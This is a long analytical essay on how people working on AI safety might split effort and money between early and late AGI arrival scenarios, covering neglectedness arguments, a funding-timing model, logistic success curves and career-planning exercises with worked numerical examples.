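Age and experience matter too. One respondent didn't expect to be able to help much within four years, so they gave most weight to scenarios where AI arrives 4 to 25 years after 2020. An established researcher with the same forecast could reasonably have given most weight to earlier arrival.

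### What changes while people wait

Savings, salaries and the number of people working on AI safety would probably all grow with time, which favours late AI. Kokotajlo thought this was a weak reason because he didn't believe a lack of money was holding the field back. Knowledge seemed more important to him, but he didn't think all future knowledge should count as an advantage of late AI. If AI is close, people already know a good deal about what it will look like, whereas if it is far away, they know less and may need years to catch up. He guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out, though he wasn't sure.

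He also questioned whether later arrival dates for AI are always less neglected. If AI took a moderate time to arrive, the subject would become more prominent and the field would grow. If it took very long, an "AI winter" might come first, a period when progress disappoints people and funding dries up. Safety researchers might then seem like discredited doomsayers, and few people would be working on the problem when progress resumed. The most neglected dates could therefore be the very early and the very late ones.

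Some scenarios in which AI arrives late also matter less because people will no longer be able to affect them. Cotton-Barratt had made this point about other catastrophes, and Kokotajlo added a new world war and a breakdown in society's ability to reason together. If such an event had a 2% chance each year of ending the field's influence, a figure invented for illustration, the field would on average keep about 90% of its influence after five years and 55% after thirty. This alone would give it about 1.7 times as much leverage over AI that arrives in five years as over AI that arrives in thirty.

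Researchers may also lose influence because companies and governments commit to a course some time before transformative AI arrives. This hurts work that assumes AI will arrive soon more than work that assumes it will arrive later. If the last useful moment is two years before arrival, someone preparing for AI in five years loses 40% of the available time, while someone preparing for AI in twenty years loses 10%.

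Kokotajlo's views on takeoff also gave him a reason to focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. He thought a later arrival would probably mean a faster takeoff, because more hardware would be available to any new method. A fast takeoff would leave less time for "warning shots", accidents that alert people to the danger without ending in catastrophe. If the chance of avoiding disaster were 10% with warning shots and 1% without, he thought his work would probably add more in the world with them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had argued in 2014 that researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs, because little other work would be available to help. The two arguments conflict only if a fast takeoff is so hard to survive that the first few researchers can barely improve the odds.

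### Uncertainty about the size of the field

None of this quantified the strength of the neglect argument. The person who started the online discussion *how much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* had seen no thorough analysis of it and said funding was available for the right person to do one. The only full answer was about an easy mistake to make with Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule.

Suppose that AI comes late and there is a 50% chance that the world takes the danger seriously, so that the field grows 10,000-fold. There is also a 50% chance that the world ignores it and the field stays the same size. Let the value of a contribution be 1 if the field doesn't grow. The expected value of a contribution to late AI is then:

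0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/10,000 = 0.50005

The contribution loses about half its value. Averaging the two field sizes first gives about 5,000, and 1/5,000 is 0.0002, which makes late work look almost worthless. That answer is too low by a factor of 2,500. The average of 1/x is always at least as high as 1 divided by the average of x, and the gap grows as people become less certain about x.

The same correction affects the 2015 direct-work model. The table keeps Cotton-Barratt's median estimates, including an average of 10 for the ratio of total work, but varies how uncertain people are about that ratio.

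| Work on late AI, as a multiple of work on early AI | Multiple to use in the model | Value of early work relative to late work |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 5 or 15, equally likely | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% chance of 1, 90% chance of 11 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 or 19, equally likely | 1.9 | 0.63 |

Moderate uncertainty about the field's growth does not overturn the case for prioritizing early AI, but an even chance that late AI will get no more work than early AI does. The case therefore depends less on how large the field could become than on how confident people are that it will grow at all, and its growth since 2022 has changed how confident it is reasonable to be.

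The calculation also affects what work to do on late AI. In the 10,000-fold example, almost all the expected value comes from the case where the field stays small, so someone working on late AI should choose projects that would be useful if few others ever joined, and worry less about duplicating the work of a huge future field.

This answer assumes that a unit of work is equally useful whenever people do it, and that work today doesn't affect how many people join later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model had already dropped the second assumption, and the same discussion addressed the first.

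### Work in the final years before AI

If the field stays the same size and all work counts equally, AI that arrives in 15 years gets 15 years of work, and AI that arrives in 60 years gets 60. Under the 1/x rule, an extra year of work is then worth four times as much in the early case. But perhaps only the last ten years before AI arrives matter, because only then can researchers study systems similar to the dangerous ones. In that case, both scenarios get ten years of useful work, and early AI is no more neglected than late AI.

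There are also intermediate possibilities:

| Value of earlier work compared with work in the last ten years | Useful years if AI takes 15 years | Useful years if AI takes 60 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| A tenth | 10.5 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Half | 12.5 | 35 | 2.8 |
| The same | 15 | 60 | 4 |

If work done more than ten years before AI arrives is worth little, preparation for late AI may be poor, but a researcher can do little about that today except build skills or recruit people who will be active in the final decade. Someone who expects AI in five years thinks that decade has already begun and should do the research now. The same belief about when work matters can therefore support opposite choices, depending on the forecast.

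Researchers also can't easily tell when the final decade has begun. One who saves her effort for it will miss it completely if she is wrong by ten years. Ord's points about serial depth and growth further limit how much effort anyone should save for later.

Preparing for early AI also involves personal sacrifices. One reader asked what people would regret giving up if the world didn't end, and thought the biggest such decision was probably whether to have children and how much energy to put into raising them.

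### Whether early AI is hopeless or neglected

David Krueger faced this question in practice when he chose a faculty post at Cambridge over a job in industry. In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), he estimated that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, against about three for someone in industry. He thought academia became clearly better within five to ten years, and agreed with a reader that the range should be 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a PhD. In his view, people would have to be quite confident in very short timelines to prefer industry. He was also pessimistic about the chances of success if AI came that soon, and thought people had more leverage if it took at least a decade.

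A fellow researcher replied that good research may attract more people than mentoring does, since students can get mentoring from ordinary PhD programmes. If so, the ten-to-three comparison overstates the advantage of academia. Krueger also accepted that someone inside the project that builds transformative AI would have more influence than an outsider, though it is hard to predict which project that will be.

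In September 2022, a year into the job, he extended the argument. He thought people were wrong to focus on whichever timelines seemed most likely, because they should also ask where work would be effective and neglected. If timelines were short, the work might be hopeless. And since so many people were already making this mistake, short timelines might be less neglected than the usual argument assumed.

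A reader replied that the neglect argument was far stronger than Krueger allowed. If the field kept growing at its 2022 pace, the total effort over 20 years could be almost 1,000 times the effort over five years, and under the 1/x rule work would have almost 1,000 times the leverage if AI came in five years. The size of this number depends heavily on the growth rate. The table counts only future work:

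| Growth of the field per year | Total work over 20 years, as a multiple of work over 5 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 42 |
| 57% | about 970 |

A ratio of nearly 1,000 requires growth of about 57% a year for two decades. At that rate, a field of 300 people would grow to about 2.5 million. Growth on that scale could happen if AI becomes the world's main concern, but it isn't a reasonable default assumption. Uncertainty about growth also lowers the ratio, because even a small chance that the field stops growing adds a lot to the average of 1/x, where x is the size of the field.

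The reader's overall guess was more moderate. It was that each decade of delay cut the value of work by a factor of ten, combining a twentyfold loss because the field would be larger with a twofold gain because the problem would be easier to work on. Another reader suggested a factor of three to five. Over the 15 years between the two dates, a factor of ten per decade becomes about 32, and three to five becomes about 5 to 11. With a leverage of 32, the five-year case deserves as much attention as the 20-year case even if its credence is only 3%. With a leverage of 5 to 11, the required credence is about 16% to 8%.

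Crowding matters much more at the lower ratios. If twice as many people as expected are working on AI within five years, each person's leverage roughly halves. That would barely affect a choice based on a ratio of 1,000, but it could reverse one based on a ratio of 4.

The reader also asked how pessimistic someone would have to be about early AI for the low chance of success to outweigh the neglect of that scenario. Under the simplest form of the 1/x rule, this happens only if the field is too small to have any chance. The reader suggested a more realistic model in which the problem's difficulty follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Most of the probability then lies around a best guess of the difficulty, and a field far too small for that level of difficulty gains little from one more person.

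Suppose the standard deviation of this bell curve is a factor of ten, and the late field will do ten times as much work as the early one. Late work then has more leverage only if the early field's chance of success is below about 0.25%. If people know the difficulty more precisely, with a standard deviation half as large on the logarithmic scale (a factor of about 3.2), the threshold rises to about 1.6%. On either version of this model, someone who gives the field a 5% chance if AI comes in five years should still expect an extra unit of research to do more good in that case, even if the situation feels hopeless.

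The model covers only research that people can finish before AI arrives. Krueger chose academia mainly because of the people he would train, but students who have just finished their doctorates when AI arrives can add very little. The reader accepted that very effective recruiting might make up for the neglect penalty in some cases.

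## 2022: a spending model, and when to bet on late AI

Krueger and his readers compared hours of research, but the same problem applies to money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) addressed it in October 2022, a month after Krueger restated his view. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Money left unspent when AI arrives does nothing for safety, so a funder who expects early AI should spend quickly, while one who expects late AI can let savings grow. The best rate of spending therefore shows how heavily a funder should bet on early AI.

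Their model also gives conditions under which a funder should prepare for late AI even though early AI is more likely. The neglect argument leaves open whether people have more leverage in a more dangerous scenario, and the model's S-shaped curve helps with that question.

### How the model works

In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, which Cook put at about $4 billion. The funder can save it or spend it on research or influence. Research covers safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how AI gets developed, through personal contacts or legislation. Savings grow at 20% a year at first, roughly the recent growth in funding from effective altruism, the movement whose donors paid for much of this work. Growth later slows to 8.5%, about the historical return on American shares.

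With Cook's best guesses filled in, the three quantities change like this:

change in money = r × M − x_R − x_I

change in research = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in influence = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

- M, R and I are the current stocks of money, research and influence.
- x_R and x_I are the amounts the funder spends on research and influence each year.
- r is the growth rate of savings.
- c is the amount of influence a dollar buys, which falls as more people compete for it.

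The exponent of 0.3 on research spending produces diminishing returns, which is a reason to spread spending over time. Spending $200 million in one year yields only 1.23 times as much new research as spending $100 million, whereas spending $100 million in each of two years yields twice as much.

The last term in the second and third equations represents decay. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as techniques go out of date. Influence loses about 25% a year because the companies the funder knows may fall behind others. Influence also gets more expensive. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much of it in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

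Research and influence together make up preparedness, S. A surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. If AI arrives at a given date, the chance that it goes well is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The curve is steepest at S₀ and nearly flat when preparedness is very low or success is almost certain.

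The funder aims to maximize the overall chance of success. To calculate it, the model weights the chance of success at each date by the probability that AI arrives then. It also discounts later dates by 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes.

A schedule sets how fast the funder spends on research and on influence at every future date, and each choice affects what the funder can do later. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of such problems, gives a value to one more dollar, one more unit of research and one more unit of influence at each date. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved are all worth the same. If the saved dollar were worth more, the funder should spend less. The equations for the best schedule have no neat solution, so Cook and Corlouer solved them numerically, and they warned that their program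 doesn't always find the best schedule.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a short period before AI arrives when the funder knows it is coming and can spend some of the savings. The main results leave this out. When Cook and Corlouer allowed the funder to spend 10% of the money over six months, the value of the best schedule rose by 36%. With 20% over a year, it rose by 56%. The best spending rate before the alarm also rose, which they hadn't expected. Cook thought money would buy little research in such a rush, and guessed that doubling the spending would speed up research by less than 4%.

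### Faster spending than funders planned

Cook and Corlouer tried three forecasts and three levels of difficulty. "Easy" meant a 25% chance of success if AI arrived that year, "medium" meant 10% and "hard" meant 4%, and each harder level had a flatter curve. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Even odds of AI by 2030 | Even odds by 2040 | Even odds by 2050 |
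|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, which was less than every recommended rate in the table. The short forecast here has a median eight years away.

Greater difficulty raises the best rate of spending if AI is close and lowers it if AI is far off. The S-curve suggests why. To reach even odds, the funder needs about 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard one. A funder with decades to go can save until it can afford that much preparedness, but one with eight years can't wait for its savings to grow and has to buy as much as it can with the money it has.

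Following the best schedule brought moderate gains. Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, it did 38% better in the easy case with a 2030 median, 15% better in the medium case with a 2040 median, and under 2% better in the hard case with a 2050 median. Compared with spending exactly what the savings earned, it usually did 5% to 15% better. These gains are proportional, so if the best schedule has a value of about 0.32, as it did with one set of inputs, a 15% gain means going from roughly a 28% chance of success to 32%, after discounting. The essay also puts the gain in the medium case at around 30%, twice the figure in its table, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

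In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he found plausible. The best constant spending rate in this simulation was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. For a funder who is unsure about the date and the difficulty, this still supports spending more than 3%, but not 35%.

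### Guesses, limits and replies

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One input, the $32.3 billion that he counted as effective altruist wealth, soon went out of date, because more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. In the model, halving the starting money cuts the value of the best schedule from 0.32 to 0.22. A poorer funder should also spend a smaller share at first, because it has to save for longer to reach the steep part of the curve.

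Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it hardly accounts for safety research funded by others. This omission matters a great deal for the neglect argument, which is about that research. If outsiders will do most of the safety work on late AI, the funder's own money matters less there. Cook and Corlouer suggested raising the discount rate as a rough correction, which shifts spending towards the present. So the model's slow spending schedules for late AI are probably too slow for anyone who expects the field to grow a lot without their help.

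The model also assumes that spending can't delay AI and that the returns to spending stay the same over time. In 2022 funders were short of good projects and of staff to vet them. If patient spending would relieve those shortages, a sudden jump to 35% would waste money.

An economist who reviewed the work thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget. Someone who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will react, which turns the problem into a game that soon becomes too hard to solve. Cook replied that funders worried about AI catastrophe share a goal, so treating them as a single funder was probably close enough.

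The same reviewer found errors that he thought made the numbers unreliable. One concerned spending after the fire alarm, for which the model uses a smaller exponent to represent worse returns. Measured in dollars, half a million dollars gives about 51 units of research with the normal exponent of 0.3 and about 2 with the emergency exponent of 0.05. Measured in millions, the same sum is 0.5, and the exponents give 0.81 and 0.97, so emergency spending looks better, although the choice of units shouldn't affect the comparison. Cook pointed out that the main results had no spending after an alarm, so this error didn't affect them.

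Another reader thought a gain of up to 35% for the whole community sounded enormous, but lowering the bar for grants far enough to spend that much sounded like a terrible idea. Funders may already have paid for every project worth funding, or lavish spending might damage their reputation. The model leaves out both problems, because in it an extra dollar always does some good.

### When to bet on late AI

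Suppose a funder thinks AI will probably arrive within ten years, but also thinks that nobody could make it safe by then. The funder might save for the less likely case in which AI takes longer. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager on long timelines, and found that the model only occasionally favours it. It does so when three conditions hold:

- Success is improbable now, but would rise steeply after an amount of preparation that people could achieve within a few decades.
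- The discount rate is low.
- Influence either stays fairly cheap or isn't very important.

In the model's example, the median date for AI's arrival is 2030, the discount rate is 0.5%, and the chance of success if AI arrived immediately is 0.1%. At that starting point, one more unit of preparedness adds about 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success. After 69 more units the chance would be 50%, and one more unit would add 2.5 points, 250 times as much. If the funder can add those 69 units before a late arrival, the late case deserves most of the funder's attention, even if the funder thinks it quite unlikely.

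The other two conditions determine how much of that advantage remains after waiting. At a discount rate of 0.5%, a success in twenty years counts for 90% as much as one today, but at 5% it counts for only 37%. Less than 1% of the influence a funder buys today would remain after twenty years of decay at Cook's rate, compared with about 55% of the research. The funder would have to buy influence again near the end, when it might cost many times as much. Saving makes sense only if the price of influence doesn't rise much or if research can largely substitute for it.

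Low odds alone are therefore a poor reason to bet on late AI. If no amount of spending this century could raise the chance of success above the flat bottom of the curve, late AI is as hopeless as early AI. Cook and Corlouer found that the funder should spend at a steadier rate in that case.

The opposite bet can also make sense. With a median of 2050 and medium difficulty, they found a case for spending heavily immediately if research can't replace influence and influence is about to become expensive. This resembles the neglect argument, since influence is cheap only while few others are competing for it. But the finding applies to money and contacts, and Taylor and MacAskill later argued that funders and researchers may have reason to target different dates.

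### Does more danger mean more leverage?

The S-curve in the model is a logistic curve. The idea entered discussions of AI safety through *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security. In the dialogue, the founder of a company that plans to build drones that trade goods has no interest in making them secure. An investor hopes good advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The security expert replies that effort multiplies the odds and doesn't add percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes success five times as likely only brings them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance still rounds to 0.0%.

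The expert would think differently about a project with a 15% chance, because the same advice would do far more good there. The project starts on a steeper part of the curve, so multiplying its odds by five would raise its chance to about 47%.

If a piece of work raises the odds of success by a small percentage, the chance of success, p, rises in proportion to p(1 − p). Using the chance of disaster, 1 − p, in place of p gives the same result. The product is highest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. Greater danger therefore increases the work's leverage only until the risk reaches 50%. Of two scenarios, the one with risk closer to 50% offers more leverage.

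The table shows how many percentage points of risk a researcher removes by raising the odds of success by 1%, for four people with different views.

| Risk if AI comes early | Risk if AI comes late | Gain in the early case | Gain in the late case | Which has more leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | Early, by 2.8 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 | Equal |
| 90% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | Late, by 2.8 |
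| 97% | 70% | 0.03 | 0.21 | Late, by about 7 |

All four think early AI is more dangerous, but the danger gives only the first a reason to focus on it. On this consideration alone, the first person should favour the early case if she thinks it is more than about 26% likely, while the last should favour it only if they think it is more than about 88% likely.

People place themselves at very different points on the curve. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) thought that events could go many different ways and that humanity wasn't stuck at the bottom of the curve, so extra effort was especially valuable. Yudkowsky put the chance of survival close to zero. Two people with these views could agree on how likely each timeline is and still disagree about which one to work on.

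The size of the future field can change these answers. In Cook and Corlouer's model, each unit of preparedness multiplies the odds by the same factor, however much preparedness there already is. If the odds instead depend on the percentage increase in total work, x, in line with Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule, the gain from one more unit is proportional to p(1 − p)/x. With ten times as much work on late AI as on early AI, the first person's preference for the early case rises from a factor of 2.8 to 28. The most pessimistic person, who thinks early AI carries a 97% risk, no longer favors the late case and may have about 1.4 times as much leverage in the early one.

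### Firefighting and playing to your outs

*What timelines to act on* (Delaney, 2026) gives two arguments that depend on how likely disaster is. The first, "firefighting", is for people who think disaster is fairly unlikely. Most of the risk they see may come from AI arriving unusually soon, before anyone is ready, so those who mainly want to prevent disaster should concentrate on early dates. The second, "playing to your outs", is for people who think disaster is very likely. If humanity survives, it will probably be because AI took a long time, so they should work on the late scenarios where success is possible.

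The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions, but both approximate the same formula. When risk is low, 1 − risk is close to 1, so leverage is roughly proportional to risk, as in the firefighting argument. When risk is very high, leverage is roughly proportional to the chance of survival, as in the argument for playing to your outs. The first and last rows of the table are examples.

Firefighting becomes less accurate as risk approaches 50%. Suppose someone gives early AI a 20% chance and thinks the risk is 50% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late. Early AI accounts for 0.10 of her total risk of 0.18, so firefighting would give it 56% of the weight. But multiplying each credence by risk × (1 − risk) gives 0.050 for early AI and 0.072 for late AI, so the early case should get only 41%. She can reduce her total risk more by working on the late case, even though most of the risk comes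 from the early one.

An overall estimate of risk may also not show how much of that risk people can change. In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Garfinkel divides the possibilities into bumper scenarios, where things go well whatever people do; waterfall scenarios, where disaster is certain; and tightrope scenarios, which fall in between. He thinks people working on safety should mostly plan for tightrope scenarios. Cook and Corlouer similarly told users to enter the chance of success only for worlds where effort could matter.

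This can reverse the first row of the table. Suppose the 50% risk from early AI consists of a 40% chance of certain disaster, a 40% chance of certain safety and a 20% chance that the odds are even. Only the last part responds to effort, so the gain falls from 0.25 to 0.05. If all of the late risk responds to effort, its gain is still 0.09, and the late case now has more leverage. Before using a risk estimate to choose between dates, a researcher should ask whether 50% means that the outcome is finely balanced or that it may already be settled one way or the other.

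### Planning for convenient worlds

"Playing to your outs" comes from *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which a losing player may plan around the few cards that could still win the game. Yudkowsky had advised that humanity was almost certainly doomed and should aim to "die with dignity". Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, offered the phrase as a more motivating alternative, but thought the underlying strategy was the same.

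Yudkowsky had warned against assuming something is true because a plan needs it and all is lost otherwise. People who do this rarely stop at one assumption. If someone assumes that AI will come late, that governments will cooperate and that the technical problem is easier than it looks, and each has an independent 20% chance of being true, she is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agreed with this warning, though he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He argued that even if the problem turns out to be easy, a person who plans for an easy world will probably have guessed wrongly about what makes it easy.

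A person who bets on late AI avoids this mistake as long as she uses her real probability for the late date. In the last row of the table, the late case has seven times the leverage of the early case. If she gives the late case an 80% chance, she has good reason to work on it. If she gives it a 5% chance, the early case is worth 0.95 × 0.029 = 0.028 and the late case 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.011, so she should work on the early case despite its 97% risk.

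Christiano and Yudkowsky both recommended trying to raise the log odds of success, the scale on which the S-curve becomes a straight line. On that scale, doubling the odds is the same amount of progress whether they start at one in a million or at one in two. The scale is useful for comparing projects for the same date, because the project that raises the log odds most also raises the probability most, and an optimist and a pessimist can agree on which one it is. The scale isn't enough to choose between dates, because it leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which makes a doubling much more valuable near the middle of the curve.

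Ladish also told readers not to stake everything on one clever scheme, and to spend much of their time looking for outs. Several replied that a card player knows which cards are left in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways that AI could go well. Someone who acts on the few outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed, for instance by buying time with an aggressive tactic that turns potential allies against her. Nearsightedness makes that risk greater for a bet on late AI, so training researchers who can change direction is probably safer than making a detailed plan for one late-AI scenario.

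## 2023 to 2025: choosing a plan for one career

A funder who doesn't know when AI will arrive can split money between projects for early AI and projects for late AI. One person has much less room to do this, because five years spent on a doctorate can't also be spent at an AI company. Many people were joining AI safety in 2023, and their advisers began turning the general arguments about timelines into advice for individuals.

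### A plan for each date

Kidd had noticed that many newcomers came to expect AI soon, thought disaster likely, and dropped everything for research that would pay off only if AI did come soon. He thought many of them lacked the skills to achieve much in that time. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023), he described an exercise that he sometimes gave people instead of telling them what to do:

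1. Write down credences for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. For each date, write down the best plan for someone who is certain of that date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of disaster.
4. Weight each estimate by the credence in its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value, and "~" means "roughly". The three dates were 4, 9 and 19 years away at the time. One reader expected AGI within five years and asked why the list wasn't 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd answered that people could choose their own years. Anyone doing the exercise in December 2026 will have to choose their own, because 2027 is less than a month away.

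A plan made for 2032 will usually do some good even if AI arrives in 2027 or 2042, but the fourth step, read literally, counts only the good it does if AI arrives in 2032. The table uses invented credences and units of good to show how much this can matter for one newcomer.

| Plan | Good done if AI arrives in 2027 (20%) | In 2032 (30%) | In 2042 (50%) | Score for its own date only | Score over all dates |
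|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a short research project now | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Work as a research engineer, then lead projects | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Take a doctorate, then build a research group | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

If she scores each plan only for its own date, the doctorate comes first by a wide margin and the engineering job comes last. If she adds up the good each plan does over all three dates, the engineering job comes first. She should use the second method because it is the expected-value rule. Kidd suggested that people who dislike risk might choose a plan that does some good in all three cases. In this example, even someone who doesn't mind risk should choose such a plan, because the engineering job has the highest expected value.

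The engineering job remains the best choice over a fairly wide range of forecasts. If she keeps the ratio of her credences in 2032 and 2042 fixed, the short project is better only when her credence in 2027 is above a third, and the doctorate is better only when it is below about 9%.

Expected-impact calculations are a poor way to choose between two plans that score almost the same. One reader imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact if AI came late but thought early AI was seven times as likely. The plan for late AI then scores 14% higher, but that difference is far smaller than the likely error in either number. The reader thought that working every day on a scenario one doesn't expect could do enough harm to outweigh the 14% advantage.

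Kidd also told people to ask what would happen if everyone followed the same procedure. A reader replied that if most newcomers chose doctorates, the field would produce less research in the meantime, so mainstream AI researchers would have less safety work to engage with. But doctoral students' papers might attract more academics to the subject.

### What a newcomer can do in a year

Several readers thought newcomers were too pessimistic about the first column of the table. One said that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though most of them already had a background in machine learning, and that several respected senior researchers had only a few years of experience. This reader also thought people overestimated how long it takes to become an expert in a narrow subject such as information security. Another said aspiring researchers often chose a PhD because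 they believed they could do nothing if AI came soon, without seriously considering policy or outreach.

These replies could change the newcomer's decision, but the short project is better than the engineering job only if it would do more than 16 units of good by 2027, rather than the 10 she now estimates. A machine-learning engineer might reasonably raise the estimate that much after talking to people in the field, but someone who has never written a program probably shouldn't.

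Her estimates for the later dates should also allow for the growth of the field. One reader thought it more useful to be one researcher among 300 than one among 1,500. If those numbers stand for the total work done, a researcher would be five times as useful in the smaller field under Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule.

### Plans that can change

Another flaw in the table is that it commits the newcomer to one plan until AI arrives. A reader suggested comparing policies instead, such as "do this until 2027, and if AGI hasn't arrived by then, do that". Suppose she starts with the short project and takes the engineering job in 2028. She might do 10 units of good if AI arrives in 2027, 4 if it arrives in 2032 and 4 if it arrives in 2042. The expected total is 5.2 units, more than for any of the three original plans.

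Kidd advised people to revisit their plans often. Another reader replied that this isn't enough if they learn nothing from following the plan. Someone who plans as if 2032 were certain has no reason to include anything that would tell her whether 2032 is right or whether she would be good at the work she is putting off, even though both would be valuable to know because she isn't certain.

Suppose research would be worth 8 units if she turns out to be good at it and 2 if she doesn't, with even odds, and a policy job would be worth 5 either way. Both choices are worth 5 in expectation. If she first does an internship that shows whether she is good at research, she can choose research if she is and the policy job if she isn't, for an average of 6.5. The internship is worth doing as long as it sacrifices less than 1.5 units. This supports a reader's advice to try research before starting a doctorate,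 especially since a PhD can be lonely and unproductive for people it doesn't suit.

To work out how long to spend trying things out, one reader borrowed a rule from a mathematical puzzle about choosing among candidates who appear one at a time. The best strategy in the puzzle is to spend the first 37% of the search looking without committing. With a median of 15 years until dangerous AI, this gave the reader five or six years to explore. But the rule gives little help to people who can't say when their search began. If the reader's four earlier years of software engineering and safety study counted as exploring, only three years were left, and if a computer science degree counted too, there was less than one.

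### Doing the early work first

The policy works because the short project comes first. If the newcomer had taken the job first and saved the short project for 2028, the project would have been useless in the early-AI case it was meant for. A 2023 online comparison of short and long timelines made this a general reason to prioritise preparing for early AI. People can't prepare for an early arrival after the date has passed, but they can often put off preparing for a late one.

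The example was a planner who directs 500 people, the only ones who will ever work on AI safety. The planner thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years (2033) or 20 (2043). If everyone divides their time equally between the two cases until 2033, the 2033 case gets 2,500 worker-years. The 2043 case gets 2,500 in the first decade and, if AI hasn't arrived, another 5,000 in the second, for a total of 7,500. To give both cases 5,000, all 500 people have to spend the first decade on the 2033 case.

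Equal totals are only worth having if they do the most good. With logarithmic returns, they do. Let p be the credence in 2033 and e the number of worker-years that go to the 2033 case. The planner wants to maximise

p × ln(e) + (1 − p) × ln(10,000 − e)

and the maximum is at e = 10,000p. Only 5,000 worker-years are available in the first decade, so the best share of that decade for early AI is twice the credence, up to a limit of 100%. At even odds it is everything, and at a credence of 20% it is 40%.

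Much of the work on late AI is more useful if done in 2025 than in 2040, but the formula gives an hour of it the same value in either year. A student recruited in 2025 may be a senior researcher by 2040, when it would be too late to start training one. Treaties and systems for inspecting large AI projects may take more than ten years to set up, and Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that governments should be building such things while also preparing for early AI. Research on ageing has a similar problem, because collecting twenty years of data on the same patients takes twenty years.

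If each hour spent on late AI in the first decade does as much good as g hours in the second, the best share for early AI falls to p × (1 + 1/g), again up to 100%. The table also shows what happens when half the value of early-AI work carries over to the late case.

| Assumption | Share of the first decade for early AI, at even odds | At a 20% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Late-AI work is equally useful in either decade | 100% | 40% |
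| One hour of late-AI work now is worth ten later | 55% | 22% |
| Late-AI work can wait, and half the value of early-AI work carries over | 100% | 80% |

If early work on late AI is extremely productive, the share falls to the credence itself, and the order of work gives no extra reason to favour early AI. The argument is therefore strong for research that people could postpone without losing much, but weak for recruiting. It also depends on enough people switching in 2033, which is easier to assume of a planner's 500 workers than of people with careers and reputations in one subject.

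The value of a project that takes a long time to succeed still depends on the forecast. One researcher in reproductive genetics reported that funders had declined to fund work on the subject because AGI would come too soon for it to matter. If they meant that AGI was 90% likely within twenty years, a project that needs twenty years has a 10% chance of being in time; if they meant 40%, it has a 60% chance and is worth six times as much.

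### Which work carries over

The third row of the table assumes that work for early AI also helps if AI comes late. The 2023 comparison suggested that this happens more often than the reverse, though its author marked the claim as uncertain. Its examples of work that carries over were research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, research on the inner workings of neural networks, American regulation of AI, and better safety practices at the leading companies. Its examples of work that would be much less useful if AI came early were outreach to school pupils, a political career that starts in local office, and moving to a more influential country to gain citizenship.

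The claim looks right for these examples, but most of them compare broad, durable work with slow investments. Some work for early AI is neither broad nor durable. A researcher might write a detailed safety plan for one company's current models, or spend a year getting to know the executives who will decide whether to release them. If Cook's guesses about decay are roughly right, research keeps about 74% of its value after ten years and influence only 6%. A new kind of AI could also make much of the research obsolete.

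The reverse claim has exceptions too. Levin points out in *Timelines to what?* (2026) that training for later is more flexible than research aimed at late AI, which depends on guesses about a very different situation. Doctoral students also do research while they study, and some have published well-known safety papers before finishing. A doctorate in a group that already works on current models may therefore do some good if AI comes early, rather than the zero shown in the first table.

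Projects designed for early AGI can do harm if AGI arrives late. Some people argued in the early 2020s that if AGI might arrive before 2030, funders should accept riskier projects and less suitable founders, because there wouldn't be time to wait for better ones. A critic replied that these risks usually look worth taking only to people who treat their forecast as a fixed date. A badly run organisation can discourage others from starting a better one, and an aggressive campaign can make officials unwilling to listen to the next. So before assuming that a quick project would have some value whenever AGI arrives, a researcher should consider what lasting effects it would have if AGI took another fifteen years.

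### Age, experience and who should do what

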